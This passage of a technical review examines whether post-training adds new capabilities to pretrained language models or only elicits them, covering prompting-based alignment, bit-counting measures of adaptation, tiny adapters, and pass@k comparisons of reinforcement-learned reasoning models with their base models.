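Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rule changes a token's score, and a change of s multiplies the token's weight by e^s. One rule raises the score of the end-of-text marker as the answer gets longer, by 15 points over 250 tokens. By token 125, the marker's weight is about 1,800 times what the base model gives it. Another rule subtracts 1.5 points from the score of every token already in the answer, which cuts each token's weight to about a fifth. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use in needless refusals, and raises the symbols for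 lists and headings.

Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of its comparisons, about as many as with the best narrow training. Removing any one rule lowered the score to between 10% and 16%. The rules address the sorts of failure that an unprompted base model shows. They make the model stop, keep it from repeating itself and steer it away from a few bad openings, and none of them refers to the request.

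The results are still modest, since the prompted model won only a quarter of comparisons against a small, lightly tuned model. The researchers print three sample answers and call only one really good. Asked how the states got their names, the model described the country's size and population instead.

They also worried that base models may have seen instruction data in pretraining, so they included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately added any. It showed the same pattern as Llama-2-7B in the training experiments, though ordinary web text also contains many questions followed by answers.

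### Refusals and difficult requests

A prompt can get a base model to refuse harmful requests, but only if it includes examples of refusals. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single example in the prompt changed a base model's scores on the same six aspects. They had GPT-4o rewrite 20 ordinary helpful answers in several styles. A long, warm answer with an introduction, steps and a summary raised the average score by 1.02 points, compared with 0.18 for the original wording. None of the styles raised the safety score by more than 0.15, whereas examples in which the assistant turns down a harmful request raised it by 1.93 even before rewriting.

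Adding refusal examples to the prompt can make a model's responses worse in other ways. When Lin and colleagues expanded URIAL from three examples to eight, including another on safety, Llama-2-7b's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but all five other scores fell. A prompt has to teach the model when to refuse with a handful of examples, whereas safety training can use thousands.

Difficult requests are a more serious limit. Lin and colleagues found that open models, with or without URIAL, lagged behind OpenAI's models on mathematics, code and science. MT-Bench scores by subject also show a gap between prompted base models and their own chat versions. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 3.80 in mathematics and 4.35 in coding, while its chat version scored 7.35 and 7.85. The gap in mathematics was only 0.8 points for GPT-4.

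Style can't explain most of a gap like Llama-3's, because a wrong program stays wrong however the model presents it. But each model gave only one greedy answer per question, so the experiment can't show whether the chat version learned new skills or just became more reliable.

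## How many bits it takes to adapt a pretrained model

LIMA adapted a pretrained model with 1,000 examples, and URIAL did so with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. Other researchers have adapted models by changing only a tiny fraction of their weights. These results suggest that adapting a pretrained model takes little information, but examples, tokens and weights can't be compared directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three into bits. They ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task using a pretrained model.

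### Task complexity

A task T, in their definition, has possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring answers. In grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches it:

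C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model's weights, θ, the complexity of the task given the model is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

where P_θ is the program with access to the weights. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of the word problems would presumably be very long, since it has to read English, plan the steps and do the sums. With a good model, a few lines of code and a prompt might be enough. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task at that score.

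A model θ is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task T if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that a program of at most b bits gets the model to the score δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ), yet a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them for a relatively small b and a relatively high δ. Under this hypothesis, many tasks that need a long program from scratch need only a short one with a pretrained model.

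Task complexity is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No general procedure can find the shortest program in either case. The length of any program that reaches the target is therefore only an upper bound on task complexity, since a shorter one may exist. Finding a short program supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it.

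### Turning examples, adapters and prompts into programs

The researchers wrote their programs in Python and counted the size of the script plus any data or weights stored with it. Software libraries were free. They built three kinds of program:

| Approach | What the program stores | What it does when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Compressed training examples | Decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
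| Few weights | An adapter | Attaches the adapter to the model, then answers |
| Prompting | A compressed prompt | Puts the prompt before each question, then answers |

The compression uses the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits to store, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well takes very few bits. This is fair because the program can use the model to decompress the text, but it also means that mathematics examples take fewer bits for a model pretrained on similar ones.

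The adapters are mostly of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A, and each number in them counts as 16 bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

### What a few hundred bytes can do

The experiments used checkpoints of three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion), from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM-8K problems.

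A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on GSM-8K to 72.2%. The program is 545 bytes long, about the size of 90 words of uncompressed English. Most of it was probably code. The prompting scripts take 3,704 bits, so if this was a prompting program, as most of the shortest ones were, only 654 bits were used for examples. GSM-8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the program has about three bits per problem, too few to store the answers.

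The results on translation were similar. On English to French, Olmo 3 7B had a BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, of 22.63 with no adaptation and 34.43 with 3,992 bits. The third task was IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys rules such as "use only lowercase". All three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best IFEval scores.

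Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among the medium ones, and adapters among the longest. The gains shrink quickly as programs grow. With a program of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), Olmo 3 32B scored 78.4% on GSM-8K, the best result the researchers highlight. This program is about 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit one but scored only 6 points higher, and even the largest programs didn't do substantially better.

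### Before and after post-training

To see what each training stage contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same search on models with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. The best program for Olmo 3 7B got 1.1% on GSM-8K with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Pretraining made a good score possible, but reaching 67.6% still took about 5 million bits.

Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM-8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, and on IFEval from 49.6% to 70.5%. It also made the programs much shorter. For the post-trained models, increasing program length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM-8K, this is about a 500-fold reduction. The researchers interpret this as post-training surfacing what the model learned in pretraining.

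That reading is less certain because the post-training data of both model families included GSM-8K's training problems, or synthetic questions made from them, and material based on IFEval's rules. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain the effect. To get around the problem, they also plotted curves for translation and a test of logical inference, but they don't discuss those results in the text.

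The pretrained checkpoint comes from the end of the first stage, before mid-training, so the rise from 58.4% to 82.8% can't all be credited to post-training. For SmolLM3, mid-training used another 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 8 trillion in the first stage.

The largest reduction is also exaggerated. Reaching SmolLM3's best score before post-training took a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all the model's weights, because the program stored a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that instead stored the compressed training data, about 30 million bits, and repeated the fine-tuning would produce the same model and be more than a thousand times shorter. The researchers make the same argument against BitDelta, a 2024 method that compresses a fine-tuning update to about one bit per parameter.

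The biggest difficulty is that a drop in complexity doesn't show whether post-training elicited a capability or added it. Fine-tuning on recent news, as in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, adds facts to the model, and it also shortens the program needed to answer questions about them. The Olmo 3 family's post-training on 45 billion tokens could easily have added the few million bits that the programs no longer need.

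### Retraining only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines "superficial" by where in the network a change happens, and reaches a different answer. The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues count as superficial whatever a model can gain by retraining this layer alone, because the layers below, which relate the words of the text to each other, stay the same.

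They trained a new output layer for each base model to imitate the predictions of its chat version. These are the percentages for the base model, the base model with the new output layer, and the chat version:

| Model | GSM-8K, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 → 14.0 → 23.0 | 34 → 66 → 68 | 66 → 0 → 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 → 22.6 → 32.4 | 23 → 55 → 71 | 80 → 0 → 0 |
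| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.4 → 27.7 → 44.0 | 33 → 64 → 75 | 92 → 12 → 6 |
| Qwen, 3B | 63.8 → 67.0 → 72.3 | 40 → 65 → 74 | 29 → 0 → 0 |

The new layer recovered nearly all of the safety gain and most of the gain in truthfulness. It recovered a little over half of the mathematics gain for the Llama models, but only a quarter for Mistral. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial but that reasoning needs deeper changes.

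One of their examples is a bakery problem about three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model ignored the quantities and added 68, 80 and 55. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. The new layer corrected the approach, and the remaining error looks more like unreliable addition than a missing skill. However, the researchers took only one greedy answer per question, so they can't tell how often the base model would have answered correctly.

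Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the output layer is a poor way to adapt a model. When they tried it on Olmo 3 7B, the programs were long and the scores low, far from the best they had found by other methods. They also see no reason to count only knowledge that a single linear layer can read out as superficial. The output layer is also large. Llama-2-7B's has about 131 million parameters, which take up over 250 megabytes at 16 bits each.

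Because a short prompt achieves more than a retrained output layer, this reply counts against the conclusion that reasoning gains can't be superficial, but it doesn't refute the finding itself. A prompt affects every layer's processing, so it makes sense that it can improve reasoning when a change to the last layer can't.

### What a target score does to the hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves in mathematics by naming a target score. Some tasks may need an arbitrary amount of information to do almost perfectly. Each point on a rising curve is then one pair of program length and score, and both groups can accept all of the points.

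This answers the objection but makes the hypothesis much weaker. Zhou and colleagues claimed that models learn their capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, which evidence could contradict. The new version only requires "relatively" short programs and "relatively" high scores for "many" tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set thresholds because they see no principled way to choose them, so no single curve could refute the hypothesis. They offer a way to measure how superficial an adaptation is, which is more useful than a yes or no.

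A more demanding target would be the score of a good post-trained model. The pretrained Olmo 3 32B got no higher than about 78% on GSM-8K with any program, while SmolLM3, with a tenth as many parameters, reached 82.8% after post-training. Part of the difference may come from GSM-8K training problems in SmolLM3's post-training data. But the later stages of training may also have taught SmolLM3 something that none of the programs could give the larger model.

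The hypothesis also requires tasks that are complex without a model, and nobody can estimate that complexity. The researchers only presume that it is high for grade-school mathematics. An upper bound is easy to find, since a program could always include the model's weights, but that bound may be far too high. Program length ignores running time, so a difficult task can look simple. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of computation to learn superhuman chess from random weights by playing against itself, but the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training code make up a fairly short program for the task.

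### Adapters with a handful of parameters

All of these programs relied on prompts or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning seems to need even smaller changes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which shrinks an adapter to as little as one trainable number. For each weight matrix W, it takes the two strongest directions from a standard decomposition, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, and mixes them:

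W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The small matrices P are random and never change. Training sets only the u numbers v, and every layer can share the same ones.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM-8K using only 13 trainable parameters, which fit in 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model reached 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning, compared with 83% for supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%.

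Their proposed explanation is that a reward carries very little information. If the model makes four attempts at a problem and each is either right or wrong, the rewards provide at most four bits. Over three passes through 7,500 problems, that makes at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it is wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Supervised fine-tuning has to learn that wording too, and a small adapter doesn't have the capacity for it.

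The size of the gain is uncertain. The text gives 76% as the untrained model's score on GSM-8K, but a table in the same paper gives 88.2%, which would cut the gain from 15 points to about 3. On harder tests the table shows a clearer effect:

| Trained parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
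| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

By these figures, training 13 parameters recovers about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model, and training 196 recovers 87%. But Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, so differences in testing could account for some of the gap. The starting model was also a chat model that Alibaba had already post-trained.

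Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026, *How Low Can You Go*) independently tested ten models, including base models, with the same setup. Results depended heavily on the model family. With four or fewer trained parameters, the base models Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points from reinforcement learning. The base model Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 with four parameters and 16.9 with 256, compared with 28.5 from a LoRA adapter with 81 million. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Morris's team had used, gained only 2.9 points even with LoRA. Full training added 13.6 points in the table above, so the untrained score there was probably too low.

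The Qwen result is still striking, because four numbers that mix random matrices can't encode a new mathematical method. They can only strengthen or weaken something the network already does. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would explain why Llama responds so much less. Even for Qwen, though, training 256 parameters gave less than 60% of LoRA's gain. The rest could come from elicitation that needs a larger adapter, or from a skill that the base model lacked.

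A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal state while it runs. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors with reinforcement learning and recovered a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector at the last layer acted mainly on the first token of the answer, where it favoured words such as "To" and "Step". Chen's team had found the same change in the bakery problem, where "To" replaced the start of a heading.

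*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors matched full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. This is direct evidence for elicitation under the paper's assumption that a vector can only strengthen features a network already has. The exceptions included Llama 3.1-8B on GSM-8K, where only LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

Larger adapters are weaker evidence of elicitation. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, used only 100 problems to train LoRA adapters to imitate models that had been through reinforcement learning. The adapters matched those models on MATH-500 and GSM-8K with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.3% is 21 million parameters, or 42 megabytes, which is plenty of room for new skills. *Tina* (2025), which trained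 LoRA adapters by reinforcement learning, argues that they mainly teach the form of reasoning, because more training made them worse. Overfitting could also explain that result.

### Few bits can still be hard to find

Program length doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. A 128-bit encryption key is short, but nobody could find it by guessing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters for GSM-8K on 395,000 examples but counted only the adapter. For IFEval, they had a post-trained reasoning model, Olmo 3 32B Think, write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts, and they trained on the correct ones. By Li and Liu's standard, such training could create a capability, however few bits the adapter takes up.

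The search for good settings can be fairly short when an adapter is very small. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, a typical reinforcement learning run generated about 101,000 answers to set one to four numbers. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next setting, matched the reinforcement learning result after about 2,000 answers, averaged over four model families. The gains were small, at 1 to 3 points.

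A solution that takes few bits to single out can also take the base model many attempts to produce. If the base model gives a correct solution with a probability of one in a million, singling it out takes only about 20 bits, so making the model give it every time is a trivial change by program length. But the base model is unlikely to produce that solution in any realistic number of attempts, so the same change creates a capability by the standard of accessible support.

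A 208-bit adapter that improves answers to thousands of different problems is better evidence of elicitation, because it is too small to contain the solutions and the model must work them out itself. But this doesn't show that the model could solve them before the adapter was trained. Morris and colleagues report only the model's average accuracy before that training, not how many of the problems it could solve with hundreds of attempts at each.

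## Reasoning models and their base models over many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes a reasoning model more reliable, its base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Theory gives some reason to expect this, at least when training keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Why reward training reweights answers

Take a prompt x and all the answers y that a model could give to it. The base model gives each answer a probability p₀(y|x), and a program gives it a reward R(x, y), for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then looks for a new distribution q that earns a high reward without moving far from the base model:

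maximise E_q[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from q. The second is the KL divergence between q and the base model, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized.

Li and Liu derive the best q. Suppose we add a tiny amount of probability to one answer. The average reward changes at the rate R(x, y), and the cost changes at the rate β(log(q/p₀) + 1). At the best q, shifting probability from one answer to another can't help, so the difference between the two rates must be the same number c for every answer:

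R(x, y) − β · [log(q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) + 1] = c

Solving for q gives

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other.

With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The effect depends heavily on where the right answer starts:

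| Chance of a right answer before | Chance after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% |

Success on the first problem goes from rare to likely. The last is still impractical to solve, since it would take about 4,700 attempts to have an even chance of solving it once.

With a smaller β, such as 0.07, the formula raises even the one-in-a-million answer to about 62%. But the formula assumes that the reward acts on every possible answer, while real training rewards only the answers the model produces. With eight attempts at a problem in each pass over the data, the model would need about 87,000 passes to have an even chance of producing that answer once. Many recipes, including DAPO, leave out the KL term. Their models stay tied to the base model mainly because they learn from their own attempts.

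Under the formula, the trained model is more likely than the base model to answer any given problem correctly. Its pass@k curve should therefore stay above the base model's at every number of attempts k, with a gap that shrinks as k grows.

### The curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, using the same prompts for both and drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. They found that the models' success rates cross as the number of attempts grows. The team, from Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published the paper in April 2025 and revised it in November.

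| Task | Starting models | Trained versions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM-8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, Minerva, Olympiad |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
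| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | A version trained with EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics comparisons start from base models. The two programming models had already gone through chat training or distillation, so comparisons with them show what RLVR adds to earlier post-training.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than their base models, by nearly 30 points for Oat-Zero and DAPO on AIME 2024. As the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, many in physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and image problems.

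The base models had no solved examples in their prompts, and many of their answers were badly formatted or made no sense. This probably exaggerates the gain from RLVR at k = 1. It also makes it more impressive that the base models overtook the trained ones at high k.

Yue and colleagues also looked at how often Qwen2.5-7B solved each Minerva problem. After RLVR, there were more problems that it solved nearly every time, fewer that it solved 10 or 20% of the time, and more that it never solved. Its average accuracy rose because it became reliable on problems it had solved occasionally, though it stopped solving some that it had solved only rarely.

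The reweighting formula can't explain those losses, because it treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all problems, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. The loss of variety explains only part of the drop. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training, which should have kept the model closer to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

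### One model through 450 steps of training

The most detailed figures come from an experiment in which the team trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They split a set of competition problems into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, and used MATH-500 as a different kind of test. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in percent.

| GRPO steps | Training problems | Test problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
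| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. The much smaller pass@1 gain on the test problems shows that the model was overfitting. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on too few problems, and a larger training set might have reduced it.

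The team also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. Their pass@256 scores on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six slightly beat the base model's 69.1%. All six beat it on MATH-500. These results are weaker than the paper's summary, in which base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark, and it would be fairer to call this experiment a tie at 256 attempts.

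A tie still supports the elicitation view, since the trained models' lead at k = 1 was large. Yue and colleagues measure the remaining gap by subtracting a trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. By the scores in their table, the gap for all six algorithms was 41 to 45 points on the test problems and 21 to 23 on MATH-500. On the test problems, the algorithms closed only 23 to 30% of the distance between the base model's pass@1 and pass@256. If the base model's pass@256 is a fair measure of what it can do, RLVR elicited less than a third of the available improvement on those problems.

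### Whether the two models find the same solutions

Two models with equal pass@k scores could still solve different problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, with 19 solved by both. Only the trained version solved problem 430, which may reflect a new ability or just luck.

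The AIME overlap is weaker evidence than the programming overlap. The pass@k curves for AIME run to 1,024 attempts, enough for random guessing to get about 19 of the 30 problems right, but guessing hardly ever produces a program that passes all its tests.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

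perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

T is the number of tokens, and the sum adds the log probabilities that the model gave them. A perplexity of 1.25 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was 80%. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, at the lower end of the range for the base model's own solutions. The researchers conclude that the base model was already likely to write them, and that RLVR adds no new reasoning paths.

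This is the weakest part of the paper because the test covered two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a few decisive ones hardly affect it. Suppose the base model gives five tokens in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in 10,000 each. They raise the perplexity by about 5%, but make the solution 10²⁰ times less likely. The earlier token comparison found that DAPO changed some predictions the base model had been confident about, and changes like those would hardly affect perplexity.

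### Distillation raises the whole curve

Distillation gave a different result. The team compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, the developers' chat version, Oat-Zero (trained with RLVR), and a version DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested.

This fits Li and Liu's point that the source of the candidate answers is what matters. They add that describing training as reweighting no longer makes sense when the examples include behaviour to which the base model gives almost no probability.

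The claim that post-training only elicits capabilities is false in general, because distillation is a form of post-training and it enabled a model to solve problems that its base model had not solved. The evidence supports a narrower claim much better, that short RLVR on a model's own attempts mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

Distillation doesn't show that post-training can produce a skill from nothing, however. DeepSeek-R1 started from a much larger base model, and its solutions may carry over knowledge from that model's pretraining. The small model gains a new capability, but that capability may only have been transferred from the larger model.

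### Right answers from wrong reasoning

High pass@k scores in mathematics may include lucky guesses, and a base model that guesses widely would benefit most. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took the GSM-8K problems that each model had solved at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts, and read every solution with a correct answer. At least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25.

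They did the same for AIME 2024, after removing problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning, which left 18. Of these, the base model had solved seven of the hardest kind. One of those seven was ambiguous, and the base model had a sound solution to five of the other six. The trained model had sound solutions to four of its six.

These checks suggest that the base model wasn't just guessing, but they cover very few problems, and judging whether a solution is sound is harder than it seems. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions as correct examples. One counts the residents of a town who own all four of certain items, and it makes two mistakes in the final calculation. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates the total to subtract as 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, and it gets the right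 answer, 73. The method was correct, so this is more than a guess, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, designed a measure to address this objection. Their CoT-Pass@K ("CoT" for chain of thought, the written reasoning) counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both the right answer and sound reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so a smaller reasoning model judged each one several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its judgements.

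With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RLVR model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter measure, the DAPO model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorized the answers. RLVR made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and none on Minerva.

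This is the best evidence against the elicitation view from models of this kind. If the base model can't write a sound solution to some AIME problems in 1,024 attempts and the trained model can, RLVR has made those solutions reachable within any ordinary number of attempts. Guessing also can't explain why the curves crossed in programming. The main reason for doubt is the judge, which accepts only complete and accurate reasoning and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long, explicit solutions. It may therefore mark down a base model's solution that has the right idea but skips steps.

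Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that a sound attempt ends in the right answer, and b the same chance for a flawed one. With the GRPO advantage that DeepSeek used, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − s)(a − b)/σ  flawed: −s(a − b)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of attempts are sound, and sound ones succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%, these come to about +1.5 and −0.4. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever a is larger than b. But this holds only on average, and a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training themselves, the model was soon right nearly every time on the easier training problems, yet a substantial share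 of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether that reasoning is enough to support the answer. It finds that RLVR does not in general improve either. Models could solve many of the paper's generated puzzles without writing any reasoning, so their accuracy could rise without their reasoning improving. On matrix manipulation, for example, the written steps often shrank to a rough plan. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model's reasoning has improved.

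### Small models, short runs and the value of one attempt

The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, and their RLVR training was short. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps with eight attempts per problem, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 16 attempts, starting from a far larger base model. When Yue's team raised the number of training attempts from 8 to 32, pass@k at high k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake its base model, and some later projects, including ProRL, report that it can. The results of Yue and colleagues are good evidence about the open RLVR recipes of early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the reasoning models that large companies sell.

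Another objection is that few people use a model this way. Users usually want one good answer, and 256 answers help only if there is a reliable way to pick out the right one. Programmers with good tests have one, but most people don't. For them, going from 10% to 28% on a single attempt matters far more than a base model's extra coverage at k = 256. Yue and colleagues accept this, and say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its usefulness.

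Making a model more reliable at short steps can also make it capable of longer tasks. In the earlier 20-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds once in a million attempts. If RLVR raises the rate to 90% per step, the model succeeds 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, so RLVR only elicited that ability, but by the standard of accessible support it created the ability to do the whole task. This may matter more for AI agents, which often need many steps, than for exam questions.

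### Reflection in base models

Reasoning models stop to question their own work, often with the word "wait". DeepSeek described this reflection as emerging during reinforcement learning, and it seemed the most clearly new of these models' skills. If base models already reflect this way, that supports the view that post-training elicited the skill rather than added it.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) measured reflection in 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the OLMo-2 models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers planted errors in worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, so that the solutions reached a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," and let the model continue. In 231 of 240 combinations of a checkpoint and a dataset, the model recovered from a planted error at least once. Checkpoints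 with more pretraining recovered from more errors (the correlation with the logarithm of the computation used was between 0.70 and 0.84).

Models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. On questions that all checkpoints of the same size had got wrong, they corrected at least one answer in 154 of 240 combinations. With more pretraining, they admitted mistakes clearly more often, but the rate at which they fixed them rose much less, with a correlation of only 0.26 on GSM-8K and 0.09 on trivia. One corrected answer per combination is weak evidence of self-correction, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance.

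Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected without help in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, while a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in almost all of them. When the base model continued the distilled model's reasoning from the point just before the word "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

An increase from 0.6% to 18.6% with no training is good evidence that the base model had learned when a remark like "wait" is appropriate, but not that reflection helped it. In the paper's example of spontaneous reflection, a competition problem about a number sequence, the base model "reconsiders" a step and then answers 2 instead of the correct 504.

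A second experiment gives better evidence that reflection can be useful. Zhu and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal state that separates the moments before a reflection from similar moments without one. Adding this direction while the model ran increased reflection and raised accuracy by up to 12% on some benchmarks, and subtracting it shortened the answers by over 32% with little loss of accuracy. They could control reflection this way in both the base model and the distilled one. As with the steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, adding a fixed direction can strengthen only what the network already does.

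Neither study can show exactly where the habit came from. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, which may well contain worked reasoning from other models. OLMo-2's data is open, so the Essential AI result is more informative on this point.

### Reinforcement learning on a known pretraining mixture

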